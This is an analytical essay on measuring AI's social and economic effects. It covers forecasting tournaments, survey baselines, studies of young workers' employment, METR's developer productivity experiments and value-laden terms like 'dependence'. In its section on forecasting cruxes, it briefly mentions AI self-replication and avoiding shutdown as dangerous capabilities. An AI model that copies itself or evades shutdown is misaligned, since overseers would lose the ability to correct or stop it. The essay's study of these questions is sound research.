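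A prediction that more precise AI becomes harmful past some threshold is testable only if the person making it says roughly where the threshold lies or what people would see on reaching it. Otherwise, they can move the threshold whenever the harm fails to appear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) defends the result of Acemoglu and colleagues against popular accounts in which more precise AI is always worse. It argues that a conditional threshold is a hypothesis researchers can calibrate and refute, while a claim of steady harm is not. This contrast seems overstated, because one well-measured lasting benefit would refute the claim that more precise AI is always worse.

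Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises analysts who think they already know the answer to ask what would change their minds and then look for it. For an AI indicator, this means writing down before the data arrive which readings would be evidence of progress, which of danger, and which of neither.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody knows that a fall in detection has a probability of 0.7 if things are going badly. In medicine, researchers can estimate such probabilities by giving a test to patients whose diagnosis they have established in another way. *Sense and sensibility* describes a study of rules for spotting real shifts in a series of measurements. The researchers simulated the data, so they knew which series contained a shift and could count how often each rule was right. We can't estimate probabilities this way for the AI transition, because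 we have no collection of finished transitions sorted into good and bad.

The usual reply is that anyone who draws a verdict from a reading already relies on such probabilities, and that stating them shows where people disagree. Suppose a critic of the planted-error example puts the probability of a fall at 0.6 if things are going well, because reviewers will naturally get out of practice when AI catches most errors first. He accepts the original observer's 0.7 if things are going badly. If he starts from even odds, the fall raises his probability that things are going badly to only 54%. He and the observer can now see that they agree about what a bad transition looks like but disagree about whether human reviewers would keep their skills in a good one, and they can look for evidence on that narrower question.

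The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a demanding eight-week trial of this approach in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records), and eleven were concerned experts. The participants looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

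Stating probabilities helped locate the disagreement. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though widely discussed, were not strong cruxes. A better one was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

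Yet the two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap once its answer was known. Its researchers did not know how strongly the cruxes were correlated, so they could not say how participants would respond to several answers at once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar outcome from an earlier, larger tournament, where four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments did not materially move either side.

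Some of that tournament's short-term questions now have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI progressed faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But across the 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Being right about how fast the indicators would rise therefore did not show that someone's view of the danger was right.

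These studies concern existential catastrophe, which is much narrower than a transition going badly, and the participants in the 2023 collaboration were few and chosen for their disagreement. Still, the studies suggest that the reply to the objection about half succeeds. Stating probabilities shows which readings matter to whom and exposes people who count every result in their own favour, but it doesn't make anyone's numbers correct. An observer who reports "78%" should therefore also report how the result changes under other defensible estimates. With 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0.2 and 0.7, the fall in detection gives a 60% probability of "badly", and with 0.1 and 0.8 it gives 89%, so the evidence favours "badly" across that range but varies in strength.

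Better indicators would also reduce the dependence on guesswork, because a reading that is far more probable under one hypothesis than another still favors that hypothesis even if the probability estimates are quite inaccurate. Some evidence suggests that researchers can find such indicators by deliberately looking for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* describes interviews with 24 experts and skilled forecasters to produce informative questions about AI risk. The resulting questions had a higher expected effect on people's forecasts than questions produced in the usual ways.

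## Baselines and the choice of comparison

People judge whether an AI indicator is high or rising fast by comparing it with four common baselines: its level before AI arrived, its earlier trend carried forward, its level in comparable places or groups, and a target someone has set.

### One tax office, four comparisons

Suppose that a tax office decided 10% of its cases without human review in 2015, using simple rule-based software, and 30% in 2022. It then adopted AI, and in 2026 it decided 45% of cases without review. Comparable offices stand at 55%, and the office's own policy is to stay at or below 40%. (All figures for the tax office in this section are illustrative.)

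| Baseline | Value | The 2026 reading of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Level before AI (2022) | 30% | 15 points above |
| Earlier trend, carried forward | about 41% | about 4 points above |
| Comparable offices | 55% | 10 points below |
| Target | at most 40% | 5 points above |

Both could be telling the truth if a critic reported that the office's unreviewed decisions have risen by half since AI arrived and the head of the office replied that the office is more cautious than its peers.

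The level before AI is the simplest baseline, but it is rarely zero. Software was already deciding 30% of the cases, so attributing the whole 45% to the AI years would make the change look three times as large as it was. Some indicators have no pre-AI level. For example, the rising trend that *Who's in Charge?* found in Claude.ai conversations can only be compared with earlier months of the same product.

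The trend baseline depends on the choice of curve. The table uses a straight line. The share rose 20 points in seven years, or about 2.9 points a year, and that rate takes it from 30% to about 41% by 2026. But the share tripled in those seven years, and the same yearly percentage growth would have taken it to 56%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, often used for the spread of a technology because it levels off before 100%, gives about 48%. The 2026 reading is above the straight line and below the other two curves, and two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

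Offices that look comparable may handle different mixes of cases. If half of this office's cases are simple, and it decides 75% of the simple ones and 15% of the complex ones without review, its overall rate is 45%. If three quarters of the cases at the other offices are simple, and they decide 70% of the simple ones and 10% of the complex ones without review, their overall rate is 55%. This office then looks more cautious even though it automates more of both kinds of case. The other offices may also all be automating more over time, so being ten points behind them would do little to reassure someone who objects to that trend.

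A target reflects a value judgment. This office set a ceiling of 40%, perhaps so that officials could answer for their decisions. A finance ministry that wanted to save money might set a minimum of 60%, and the same 45% reading would then be 15 points too low instead of 5 points too high.

None of the four comparisons by itself establishes the counterfactual, so none shows what AI caused.

### When the survey question changes

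Comparing with the past also requires that people measured the same thing then. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on how many American firms use AI, and the Bureau has changed the survey's question about AI use twice in a year.

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation, calls this measure restrictive because a firm might use AI to write marketing material or organise its accounts and still answer no. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and EIG reports that 17.3% answered yes that November. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives 18% for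 November 2025 to January 2026. By July 2026 the figure was about 22%.

Joining the two series makes use appear to rise almost sixfold in under three years, from 3.7% to 22%, with a surge at the end of 2025. About 8 of those 18 points appeared when the question changed, while about 6 came under the old question and 4 under the new one. The old figure had been rising by roughly 0.3 points a month since the start of 2024, so real growth between September and November 2025 probably accounts for only about half a point of that jump. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg charts the two wordings as separate series, with a visible break between them, and warns against reading the jump as pure growth in adoption.

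Converting the old figures to the new definition gives different results depending on the method. The new question produced a share about 1.7 times the old one, or about 7 points higher. Multiplying the September 2023 figure of 3.7% by 1.7 gives about 6%, while adding 7 points gives about 11%. Both methods fit the figures at the point where the question changed, but they imply very different growth since 2023. The ratio also varies among firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, or 2.5 times as much, though some of that will be growth. Giving each version of the question to similar groups of firms in the same survey round would have linked the old and new figures much better.

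The break between the old and new measures even makes it hard to tell whether adoption has sped up. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which is about 4 percentage points. On the new measure, the share rose from 18% to 24.6% in roughly eleven months, an increase of 6.6 points, or about 37%. Growth on the new measure was therefore faster in points but slower in percentage terms, and the two measures cover different uses anyway.

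Observers can also read too little into a series. In late November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used answers to the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and described demand as looking "surprisingly flimsy". On the broader question, Willison's figure for the largest firms then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The later rise doesn't prove the article wrong about autumn 2025, and several unofficial surveys it cited also showed a slowdown. But answers to the old question could not have shown that a firm was expanding its use of AI in marketing or accounting.

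The second change came in the round that began on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Executive Order 14434 had directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changed the terminology but not the technologies that federal law covers.

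In that round, which ran until 1 November, 24.2% of firms said yes, down from 24.6% in the round before, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. "Do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and "no" answers fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether use rose or fell depends on how we count the uncertain firms. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty. Each business answers only once every twelve weeks, so the two rounds surveyed different firms, and a careful reader would treat the change as too small to interpret.

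Definitions matter as much in comparisons between groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use it more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Because that 69% includes American firms, the gap between it and the Census Bureau's 18% probably has more to do with which firms took part and what the researchers asked them than with American firms being far behind.

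Firms' own plans can also serve as a baseline. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with this. Firms surveyed around the end of that year expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December to May, and it was about 22% by July. Adoption was growing quickly compared with the year before, but it was roughly in line with firms' plans.

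### Measuring influence without a reference point

The Census Bureau could at least go back to its old question. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harder problem, the lack of external reference points. They want to measure a social system's alignment, or how well it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. To quantify an economy's alignment, a researcher would need something to calibrate against, such as an economy whose alignment is already known.

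Every economy so far has needed human workers, so there is no example of one that doesn't to use as a baseline. The nearest cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of governments that grow more independent of their people, but the comparison is partial, because even these states need human soldiers and officials. Culture is even harder to check, because a culture that had drifted away from people's interests might also have changed what they want, and they would then report in surveys that they were satisfied with it.

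Labour's share of American GDP is a good baseline for detecting change, but it can't be used as a reference point for how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a fall to 40% would plainly be unusual. But political influence changed enormously during that century, as women won the vote nationally and Black Americans in the South won voting rights that they could actually use.

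It is also unclear how much influence people had to lose. Before AI, they had already delegated a great deal to bureaucracies, experts, markets and ordinary software. Kulveit and colleagues mention algorithms that recommend products, trade shares and run logistics, and the lawyers people need to deal with the legal system. They also cite an earlier argument that corporations' single-minded pursuit of profit can already work against human welfare. A taxpayer whose case went to a clerk in 2015 had no say in who the clerk was and very little in what the rules were. The move from clerk to software may have changed less for her than the rise from 10% to 45% suggests.

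Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the earlier systems still ran on people. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and they can question or refuse an order. This seems right about some kinds of delegation and weaker about others, since a share-trading program in 2015 could not refuse an order either. How far it applies to the tax office depends on how often the clerks departed from the result the rulebook suggested. If they did so in one case in five, taxpayers have lost something substantial, but if it was one in a thousand, the human review was mostly a formality.

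An office that kept its old files could count those cases. Most statistics on automation record how many decisions machines made, but few record how much people influenced the rest. An observer may therefore have a solid pre-AI baseline for delegation but none for human influence.

### Shifting baselines

A baseline can also disappear because the people who remember it leave. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baselines. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later decline from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, so each generation saw only a modest loss, and nobody added up the losses across generations.

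Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, illustrated the idea with photographs of anglers and their trophy fish at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get much smaller, but in the caption for the 1980s, Pauly describes the anglers as "still happy and proud".

The same could happen in the tax office. Officials reviewed 90% of cases in 2015, 70% in 2022 and 55% in 2026. An official who joined in 2015 has seen review fall by 35 points, one who joined in 2022 has seen it fall by 15, and one who joins in 2026 has seen no fall. If the newest official later helps decide how much review is enough, she may use 55% as her baseline.

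Pauly was writing about fish, so applying his idea to AI is an inference. It is plausible for workers who have never done their job without AI, because they have no memory of the earlier way of working to compare with. Researchers could test it by giving recruits and long-serving staff the same case files, with the dates removed, and asking whether each case was adequately reviewed. If the recruits accepted less thorough reviews than the long-serving staff did, that would fit a shifted baseline, but it would not show that the recruits were wrong. They might have a better idea of where the AI makes mistakes, and the long-serving staff might be attached to the way they learned the work.

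Pauly's remedy is to use information from the past. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss such information as anecdotal. Official records also need checking. According to his 2016 slides, over-reporting by China long hid a decline in world catches that began in the late 1980s. An organisation adopting AI has an advantage over the fisheries scientists because it can record how its staff work without AI while some of them still remember.

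### Does the past deserve to be the standard?

One objection is that there is no good reason to treat the years before AI as the standard. The tax office of 2022 may have been slow, careless and unfair to people who could not afford an adviser. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not arguing that existing systems are ethical or just, and they acknowledge that economies, cultures and states have produced outcomes we would now consider abhorrent.

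Shifting baselines can even support the objection. In the same conversation, the British writer George Monbiot argues that conservation in the United Kingdom protects a landscape of sheep farming, which people regard as natural although it has lost nearly all its wildlife. Protecting the tax office of 2022 might be a similar mistake if earlier rounds of delegation had already removed most of the human judgment from it. Choosing an earlier year doesn't solve the problem. An office in 1950 would have had no software deciding cases, but many of the people it taxed had less say in public life than they have now.

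The objection is a good reason not to treat the past as an ideal, but a baseline for measuring change doesn't have to be an ideal. A doctor records a patient's weight at the first visit without assuming it is healthy. Suppose the tax office got 6% of its decisions wrong in 2022 and 4% in 2026, and a fair standard would be 1%. The office has improved by 2 percentage points since the baseline but is still 3 points short of the ideal. The baseline has to be well measured and comparable with the later figure, while the ideal requires an argument for why 1% is the right standard.

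Readers tend to take the first point on a chart as the normal state of affairs, so they can easily confuse a baseline with a target. A chart of unreviewed decisions shows a rise of 35 points if it starts in 2015, but 15 if it starts in 2022. A designer can make this confusion less likely by showing both starting points and marking any target separately, with the name of whoever set it.

The past may still matter as a baseline in a different, limited way, because institutions then had the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues value. Someone can think the tax office of 2022 was bad at its job and still count it as a loss if no official is left who could refuse an unlawful instruction. Whether fewer errors would make up for that loss is a question about values, which can't be resolved by choosing among the four baselines.

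## Counterfactuals and the effects of AI

The causal effect of AI on an outcome is the outcome with AI minus the outcome there would have been without it. For one programmer's task, this might be

effect = hours with AI − hours without AI

If a worker takes six hours to do a task with AI and would have needed eight without it, the effect of AI is −2 hours. But she does the task only once, so she has to infer the eight hours. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't help much, because she would already know the solution. The same problem arises for whole economies, since we can't observe a United States in which nobody released ChatGPT. Every estimate of AI's effect therefore relies on a substitute for the missing outcome, and most disputes about effects concern whether that substitute is a good one.

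### Difference-in-differences

Economists often use jobs that AI affects less as the substitute. Suppose employment falls by 6% in jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or speed up, and by 2% in other jobs. (All figures in this subsection are illustrative.) A simple before-and-after comparison would blame AI for the whole 6%, although something has also reduced employment in the other jobs. The *difference-in-differences* method subtracts the change in the comparison group:

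(−6) − (−2) = −4 percentage points

This estimate is right only if both kinds of job would have changed at the same rate without AI, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. If exposed jobs would have fallen by 5% anyway, perhaps because companies had hired too many people during a boom, AI's effect was −1 point. If they would have grown by 1%, it was −7 points. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before AI arrived. This helps, but it can't rule out that something else affected the exposed jobs at the same time as AI.

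The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose each group has 1,000 jobs, and AI leads 40 people to take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Employment falls by 4% in the exposed group and rises by 4% in the less exposed group, so the estimate is −8 percentage points, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent dispute of this kind is about young American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. They follow a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and measure employment growth in each group from November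 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones, there would now be 110 young workers in them for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which is 19% fewer. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

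The changes are small in the aggregate. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and their total employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. The change is therefore easy to miss in total employment, and the 19% figure alone could be misread to mean that a fifth of young workers had lost their jobs to AI.

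Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as a description, not a causal estimate. Treating it as AI's effect assumes that young people's employment would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both kinds of job, and the earlier record gives some reason to doubt this. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 to the end of the pandemic boom, leaving a further decline of about 17. The fall continued for more than three years after the boom had unwound, so it is hard to dismiss as a correction. But the boom shows that employment in these occupations can diverge widely without generative AI.

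Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 points worse than those in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to about 9 points. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the adjustment removes a distortion and 9 is closer to the truth. If AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and 18 is closer. The researchers can't tell from the statistics which explanation is right, so they treat the two figures as a range.

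The gap also looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that some of the missing jobs moved to firms outside their sample.

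Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises mixed results from other researchers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar age patterns in Denmark, but the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. This is some evidence against AI being the cause, though staff can use AI without encouragement. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States, which fits the small aggregate changes in the payroll data.

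### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home spread through many of the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by exposure to each and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners, because managers find it harder to supervise them and they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. A study that measures only exposure to AI might therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

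To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Tested alone, each exposure predicted about the same decline in the share of new hires who were junior. In an occupation two standard deviations higher in exposure, roughly the gap between carpenters and financial analysts in remote work, that share fell about 5 percentage points more by 2025.

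They then put both exposures into one calculation, which relies on occupations where the two differ. Bank tellers, for example, are highly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home. In one version, the decline associated with one standard deviation of remote-work exposure shrank from 1.69 points to 1.42, while the decline associated with AI shrank from 1.34 to 0.41. In many versions, the remaining AI effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

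Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by repeating this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data. Exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. In their main comparison, the same adjustment reduced the 18-point shortfall only to about 15, and they found a similar pattern in occupations that people cannot do from home. They think the results disagree because the data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and judged who was junior partly by role, whereas the reply used age.

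The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't settle whether AI caused it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler, describing the same chart, put the downward break in late 2022.

Remote work therefore makes it less likely that AI caused the whole gap, but it doesn't show that AI had no part in it. Lambert and Schindler's method relies on its own version of the parallel trends assumption, and they don't claim to rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. The best evidence that AI contributed is probably that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and that this association weakens with age. Neither remote work nor interest rates would obviously produce that pattern. AI may well have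 caused some of the gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

The answer would affect how worried we should be. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because managers can learn to train beginners who work remotely. They think AI would call for more dramatic remedies.

### What a settled estimate would leave open

Suppose economists agreed that AI had reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs by, say, 10%. We would still need to know what happened to the people firms didn't hire. They might have found work they like just as much, or be unemployed. We would also need to know who gained, since the firms' customers may now pay less for software or legal advice.

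Even then, the verdict would depend on the values used to judge the effect. Most experts learn their trade in junior jobs, so a lasting fall in hiring could leave fewer people able to check an AI system's work in fifteen years. Someone who cares mainly about human influence might give this more weight than lower prices. An estimate of AI's effect on employment would also miss any loss of influence among people who keep their jobs, such as trainees at a law firm who now just sign documents they haven't read.

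### METR's experiments with software developers

A randomised experiment doesn't need to assume parallel trends. If researchers randomly choose which tasks people do with AI, the results on the other tasks are a fair estimate of how the AI tasks would have gone without it, apart from chance differences. METR used this design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

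Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterward the developers believed that AI had shortened their tasks by about 20%. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had observed their own work closely, presumably because they had to guess how long each task would have taken under the other condition.

The slowdown that METR (2025) measured is now out of date. It applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and to experts working on code they knew well, and METR worried even then that people would take it to mean that AI tools were generally useless. The developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, and this error remains relevant because many figures on AI and productivity still come from asking people how much AI helps them.

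METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

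When developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the comparison group no longer represents all their work. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, for a total of 38 hours out of 100. If she submits only the first six tasks, the experiment records a saving of 6 hours out of 60, so the estimate falls from 38% to 10%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the true speedup.

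A different bias could work the other way. If a developer has become rusty after a year of using AI, a task that once took her ten hours may take her twelve without it. An experiment would count the extra two hours as time saved by AI, even though her AI use caused them, because it compares working with AI to working without it now, rather than to never having had it.

The refusals are also an ambiguous indicator. One participant told METR that going back to the old way felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A person might say that because the new way is much better, because they can no longer manage the old way comfortably, or both.

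### Faster at what?

People can also answer different questions when they estimate how long their work would take "without AI". Suppose a researcher uses AI to do an analysis in eight hours instead of ten, and to build a dashboard in two hours instead of thirty. The same work would have taken her 40 hours without AI and took ten with it, so she could say that AI makes her four times as fast. But without AI she would have done only the analysis, and AI makes her only 1.25 times as fast at that.

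METR (2026) tried to separate these questions in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed and a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected.

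The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of that month's salary. METR regards this as weak evidence of AI's value because it had to estimate the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and an employer may receive much of the benefit of an employee's tools. Even perfect data would call for caution, because each person was considering losing AI while colleagues and competitors kept it.

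### When everyone else adopts

When firms compete, it matters whether the effects of AI are assessed for one firm or for society. The firm's counterfactual is a world in which it doesn't use AI but its rivals still do, while society's may be a world in which none of them use it.

Suppose two law firms use AI to write longer and more frequent bids for the same clients. The table gives illustrative figures for one firm's annual profit, in millions. The other firm is in the same position.

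| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not adopt | 10 | 6 |
| Firm adopts | 12 | 8 |

Each firm earns 2 million more by adopting AI, whatever its rival does. An economist studying either firm's decision would correctly report that AI raised its profit. But each firm earns 8 million when both adopt and 10 million when neither does, so both would prefer that neither had adopted.

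The table leaves out the clients. If the firms earned less because AI let them compete on price, the clients gained what the firms lost, and society could be better off. If the firms instead paid for bids that cancelled each other out, the money was wasted. Adoption can also help people who don't adopt, for example when a developer uses AI to improve free software. Adding up the gains of individual adopters could therefore overstate or understate the gain to society.

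The clearest measurement of such a trap comes from social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. They attached real payments to the choices to encourage honest answers. The students first considered leaving while everyone else stayed. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, so by the usual economic measure the platforms benefited them.

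The researchers then asked students about deactivating the accounts of other students at their university along with their own. The average user was now willing to *pay* $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations, but there is much less to miss if everyone leaves. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform didn't exist.

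So people can use something heavily, and even demand a high price to give it up, while wishing it had never been invented. The study doesn't show that AI is a trap, because its participants were students valuing a month away from entertainment and social contact, whereas AI can help someone finish a task even if nobody else has it. But the 29% of salary in METR's survey, like the $59, is the price of giving something up alone. To find out whether AI is a trap for these workers, researchers would also have to ask them what they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone in their field to lose it together.

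METR's experiments compare one developer's tasks with and without AI while the rest of the industry keeps using it, so they don't measure AI's effect on the industry as a whole. If every developer became twice as fast, clients might expect twice as much work, and the developers might be no better off.

### Without AI, or with AI under different rules?

A world without AI is only one of the alternatives we could compare the present with. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers could score young people's career prospects out of 100, and that the score today is 60. It would have been 50 if nobody had developed generative AI, 65 if AI had spread at half the speed, and 70 if AI had spread just as fast but firms had been obliged to keep training beginners. The effect of today's AI is then +10, −5 or −10, depending on the alternative, so an enthusiast and a critic could quote different figures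 and both be right.

The best alternative for comparison depends on the decision. Someone asking whether generative AI has been worth having so far needs to compare the present with a world without AI. That comparison is of little use to a labour minister deciding what to do, because she can't uninvent the technology. A score of +10 against no AI would be a poor reason to reject a training requirement that could have raised the score to +20. She should also compare the present with how the requirement would work in practice, including the firms that would evade it and those that would respond by hiring nobody.

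A comparison with slower AI development also depends on which countries slow down. If one country slowed down alone, its companies might lose customers to foreign rivals while its young workers still faced much the same competition from AI. If every major country slowed down, those companies would avoid this disadvantage, but AI's benefits, including any new medicines, would arrive later everywhere.

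## Value judgments in definitions and warning levels

Some of the words people use to report AI's effects, such as "dependence", "overreliance" and "loss of control", describe a situation and also suggest that something is wrong with it. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate *thick terms*. "Cruel" and "courageous" are everyday examples.

*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's three-part definition of a thick concept. A concept is thick if people apply it on the basis of facts, if applying it supports conclusions about what ought to happen, and if the cases it covers belong together because of how they bear on people's interests or values. "Dependence on AI" meets all three conditions. Whether an engineer can work without AI is a question of fact, and if she can't, that is usually a reason to do something about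 it. An engineer who can't repair her company's product without AI and a student who can't write an essay without it belong together only because we think both abilities matter. Hardly anyone worries about drivers' dependence on mechanics, though few drivers could rebuild a gearbox.

### Mixed claims

A thick term can turn an empirical finding into what *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (Alexandrova 2016) calls a *mixed claim*. This is a causal or statistical claim in which the definition of at least one variable rests on a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic judgment. One of the paper's examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of good over bad feelings, as satisfaction with life, or as functioning well, and choosing among these means judging what is good for people.

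The same sentence about AI use can take a neutral form or a mixed one (the figure is illustrative):

- **Neutral:** A year of daily AI use made the engineers 40% slower at repairing a standard fault without AI.
- **Mixed:** A year of daily AI use made the engineers dependent on AI.

Getting from the first sentence to the second requires deciding that repairing faults unaided matters and that 40% is slow enough to count, neither of which the data can determine.

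Calling something "overreliance" requires a standard for how much reliance is right. Suppose a doctor accepts an AI system's diagnosis in 95% of cases, and the system is more accurate than she is in every kind of case. If the standard is accuracy, she relies on the system too little. If her hospital also needs her to diagnose patients when the system is down, 95% may be far too much. "Loss of control" implies somebody had control and should have kept it. A manager who lets AI approve small refunds makes fewer decisions than before, but she has lost control only if she should have kept making them.

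Alexandrova lists six other ways that values enter science. They motivate research, set its agenda, limit what researchers may do to participants, influence the choice between theories that fit the evidence equally well, affect how much evidence is enough, and can lead to wishful thinking and fraud. She argues that mixed claims are a separate case. Even if a laboratory studied AI dependence out of pure curiosity, treated its participants impeccably, demanded very strong evidence and reported every result honestly, the claim that AI causes dependence would still contain a judgment about which abilities matter.

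### Can researchers take the judgment out?

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished between endorsing an ideal and reporting how far something matches it. A vet who uses an agreed definition to report that an animal is anaemic is doing only the latter. Under Nagel's approach, claims that mix facts with value judgments become conditionals, such as "*If* dependence means being at least 30% slower without AI, then a year of daily use made the engineers dependent." A researcher can assert this without accepting the definition.

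Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which "if" to study. Researchers can't adopt the public's definition, because people disagree about it, and there are too many definitions to study them all. They could leave value judgments to philosophers or voters, but these judgments come up throughout a study. Researchers studying AI dependence would have to decide whether engineers may ask colleagues for help during a test, and whether someone who could regain a lost skill in two weeks counts as dependent.

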